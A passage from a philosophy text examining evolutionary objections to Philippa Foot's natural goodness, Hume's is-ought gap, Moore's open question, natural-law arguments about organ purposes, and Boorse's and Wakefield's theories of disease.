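William FitzPatrick argues that biology doesn't support this idea. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, he accepts that hearts and behavior have real functions. But he thinks we need the history of selection to tell functions from lucky benefits, and selection favors whatever spreads the genes responsible for it, so welfare matters only when it helps spread those genes. He gives the example of male elephant seals, which fight rivals for females and are sometimes injured or killed.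 The fighting has a function, but it is hard to see how it makes a seal's life go well.

Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, applies the point to virtue. Selection doesn't make deer as fast as possible, because speed takes energy and growing time, and it probably doesn't make people as honest as possible either. Suppose two people who keep a deal get, say, 3 points each, and two who break it get 1 each. If only one breaks it, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. You make ten deals with a partner who keeps his word until you break yours, and then never does again. You get 30 points if you keep all ten deals, but 32 if you break only the last.

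| Your strategy | Your points |
|---|---|
| Break every deal | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| Keep every deal | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Keep nine, then break the last | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 |

The most successful strategy is to be honest until dishonesty is safe. Millum concludes that if acting well meant acting as selection shaped us to act, we would have to criticize people for being kind to strangers they will never meet again. Since that is absurd, he thinks moral goodness is not a kind of natural goodness.

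Chrisoula Andreou gives a harsher example in *Getting On in a Varied World* (2006), drawing on the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy. Many birds raise more chicks by neglecting the weakest than by trying to save them all. Hrdy argues that human mothers also evolved to vary their care, and that killing newborns of one sex is an extreme form of this that can leave a mother with more descendants in some conditions. Andreou doesn't defend infanticide, but she argues that Foot can't assume cruelty is a defect just because compassion has an important function, since cruelty may have one too.

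Andreou adds that a species can have more than one sound type. Some moths produce two broods a year. Spring caterpillars eat oak flowers and grow to look like them, while summer caterpillars eat leaves and look like twigs. Neither is a defective version of the other, and the same might be true of just and unjust people.

### A way of life is not a history

Foot had anticipated part of this objection. She wrote that calling a feature an adaptation places it in the history of a species, while giving its function, in her sense, describes its place in the lives of the species' members now. Her defenders Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright use this distinction to reply to FitzPatrick. Lott argues that we can tell functions from lucky benefits without appealing to history, by asking whether a feature belongs to the creature's characteristic life cycle. On this view, a male elephant seal's fights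 may even be part of its flourishing, because fighting is part of how male elephant seals live.

The distinction between history and present life is a good one, but it doesn't answer Andreou, who accepts that present functions are the relevant ones and argues that selective neglect probably still has the function it evolved to have.

To condemn infanticide however many descendants it leaves, Foot needs to claim that human good isn't the same as survival and reproduction. She held that being unable to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them isn't a defective choice, because people can reasonably live for other things. If so, something other than facts about survival and reproduction must determine what is good for people.

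Thompson answers that we know the human form of life partly from the inside. He says that treating justice as a reason is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are, and that our confidence in it must at some level be "groundless". But someone like Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks the strong should take what they can, might feel just as confident.

Parisa Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, sees a dilemma. If natural goodness is evolutionary function, it is clearly part of nature, but it doesn't match morality. If we describe human nature so that it includes the virtues, natural goodness matches morality, but it is unclear why we should call it natural. Foot's followers can say that the virtues are natural because people have a good in the same sense that oaks do. Moosavi replies that they have to show that oaks really have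 one, and that biologists can't explain it away. It isn't enough for this to seem obvious, since our everyday understanding of motion also seemed obvious until Newton's physics replaced it.

Moosavi thinks recent biology may help, because some biologists now treat whole organisms, not only genes, as central to evolution. That might show that an oak has a good of its own, but it wouldn't show that a human being's good includes being just.

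### Hume and Moore

David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. An argument whose premises contain no "ought" needs a further premise to reach a conclusion that contains one.

Hume's point doesn't stop us from calling a watch bad, because the standard is part of what "watch" means. But "you ought to replace it" doesn't follow from "this is a bad watch" unless we add that you want to know the time. Aristotle's argument needs support for its step from what humans characteristically do to how they ought to live. Foot avoids that step because, on her view, "defective will" is an evaluation from the start. But then she hasn't derived an evaluation from neutral facts, and someone who rejects her description of human life can reject her conclusion too.

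In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior pointed out that "he is a sea captain" implies that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. That is a valid step from "is" to "ought", but the captain can't work out from it what he ought to do.

MacIntyre thought that people once understood "human being" as we understand "sea captain" or "watch", in terms of a purpose, and that this was why morality made sense to them. MacIntyre (2008) attributes the apparently endless moral disagreements of modern life to the loss of the concept of a final cause. Even if this history is right, it isn't evidence that humans have a final cause.

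In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore attacked definitions of "good" rather than inferences. For any proposed definition, such as "whatever helps us reproduce", we can still ask, "This helps us reproduce, but is it good?" If "good" meant "whatever helps us reproduce", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

Moore's question therefore blocks the claim that "good" *means* "functioning as nature intended". It doesn't show that things that function well aren't good, or even that goodness and functioning well are different properties. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though water and H₂O are the same thing.

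Geach replies that Moore's question has no meaning until we add a noun, so we can answer "Is this a good watch?" but not "Is this good?" Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, notes how much Geach tries to derive from a simple point of grammar, and here he seems to derive too much. We can call something an excellent thumbscrew and still say it is bad that anyone made it.

### The purposes of organs

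Natural-law theories base morality on human nature. *Practical Philosophy* (2016) describes a broad form of this idea, in which actions are right if they contribute to human well-being. A narrower and more notorious argument, which Catholic writers have used against contraception, starts from the purposes of particular organs:

1. The sexual organs are for reproduction.
2. It is wrong to use an organ in a way that frustrates its purpose.
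3. Contraception does this.
4. So contraception is wrong.

The usual objection is that people often use their organs for other purposes, and nobody thinks it wrong. Thomas Aquinas considered this in the thirteenth century, using the example of a man who walks on his hands. He answered that walking on the hands does little harm to the man's good, whereas wasting semen works against the survival of the species. But this answer makes the wrong depend on harm, and it is hard to see how a couple with five children threatens the species by not having a sixth.

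Modern defenders, such as the American philosopher Edward Feser, distinguish using a faculty for something *other than* its end from using it *contrary to* its end. Walking on your hands doesn't stop them from being able to grasp, but Feser argues that contraceptive sex uses the faculty while thwarting it. The distinction also explains why the Catholic Church can allow couples to have sex on infertile days, since they do nothing to make those days infertile.

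The distinction handles many of the standard counterexamples, but not obviously all of them. A wine taster deliberately spits out the wine before it can nourish him. We might say tasting has a purpose of its own, such as judging what is in the glass. But then sex might also have a purpose of its own besides conception. Human couples have sex throughout the month, mostly when conception is unlikely, and some biologists think it evolved partly to keep couples together.

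Hume's point affects the second premise, because we can't infer from what an organ is for that frustrating its purpose is wrong. Defenders answer that a thing's good consists in fulfilling its ends, so it is irrational to act against one of them. But they allow a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient, and the Catholic Church approves of giving a kidney to someone else, although the kidney will never again clean its donor's blood. The defense in both cases is that the organ's end gives way to a larger good. Once we allow this, we have to ask what is good for the people involved, which the organ's purpose can't settle.

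Other natural-law theorists have abandoned the argument. Germain Grisez rejected it in 1964, although he opposed contraception. He and the legal philosopher John Finnis start instead from basic goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, which they think practical reason recognizes directly. This avoids Hume's objection, but their conclusions then depend very little on the biology of organs.

Facts about nature can still limit what we should do. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa points out that one argument from nature is clearly valid: we shouldn't waste time trying to do the impossible. He warns that people who say "you can't change human nature" are usually just talking about the status quo.

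### Disease and disorder

Doctors need to know whether a condition is a disease, and philosophers disagree about whether function alone can settle the question. Christopher Boorse, who devised the case of the leaking hose, thinks it can. On the theory he developed in the 1970s, a part's function is its typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class of people of the same sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below its typical efficiency. Whether the disease is bad for anyone and whether a doctor should treat it are separate questions about values.

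So Boorse can say that a man with a vasectomy has an impaired function without implying that anything should be done about it. But the theory has a problem with borderline cases. If the cutoff for disease were the lowest 5% of functioning in an age group, 5% of every age group would be diseased, no matter how well they all were. Boorse admitted that the cutoff is partly a matter of convention.

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of psychiatry, proposed that a disorder is a *harmful dysfunction*, meaning that a mechanism fails to do what natural selection designed it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. This definition depends on both function and value.

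| Condition | Boorse | Wakefield |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Disease | Disorder |
| One failed kidney, with the other doing all the work | Disease | Not a disorder, because it does no harm |
| Illiteracy in someone who never went to school | Not a disease | Not a disorder, because nothing has failed |

Requiring a dysfunction protects people from being called sick because others dislike their behavior. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in the American South, claimed that slaves who ran away had a mental disease, which he called drapetomania. Slaveholders thought that running away was harmful, but no mechanism in the runaways had failed. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association dropped a rule that had discouraged psychiatrists from diagnosing depression in the first two months after a bereavement. Wakefield opposed the change because he thought that intense grief is usually a normal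 response to loss.

Wakefield's account is hard to apply because nobody knows what most mental mechanisms evolved to do. Hrdy has suggested that sociopathic traits may be an evolved response to severe neglect in infancy. If she is right, then on Wakefield's account a ruthless adult who was neglected in this way may have no disorder, because the mechanism did what it evolved to do. Foot would still say that his will is defective. Whether Wakefield or Foot is right, the people he cheats would have good reason to stop him.
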